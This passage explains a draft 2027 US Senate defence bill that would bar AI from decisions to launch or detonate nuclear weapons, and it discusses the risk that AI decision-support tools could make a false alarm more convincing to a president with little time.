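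The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reported. The draft omits a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. On 22 October 2026 the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to put strong safeguards into the final act.

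Even the Senate's wording would allow software to assess whether an attack was under way and to recommend a response, as long as the president made the decision. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was already leading work on a tool to help presidents understand a nuclear crisis quickly. Such a tool could give a president more time to think by shortening the briefing. It could also make a false alarm more convincing, and a president with two or three minutes would have little chance to find the error.
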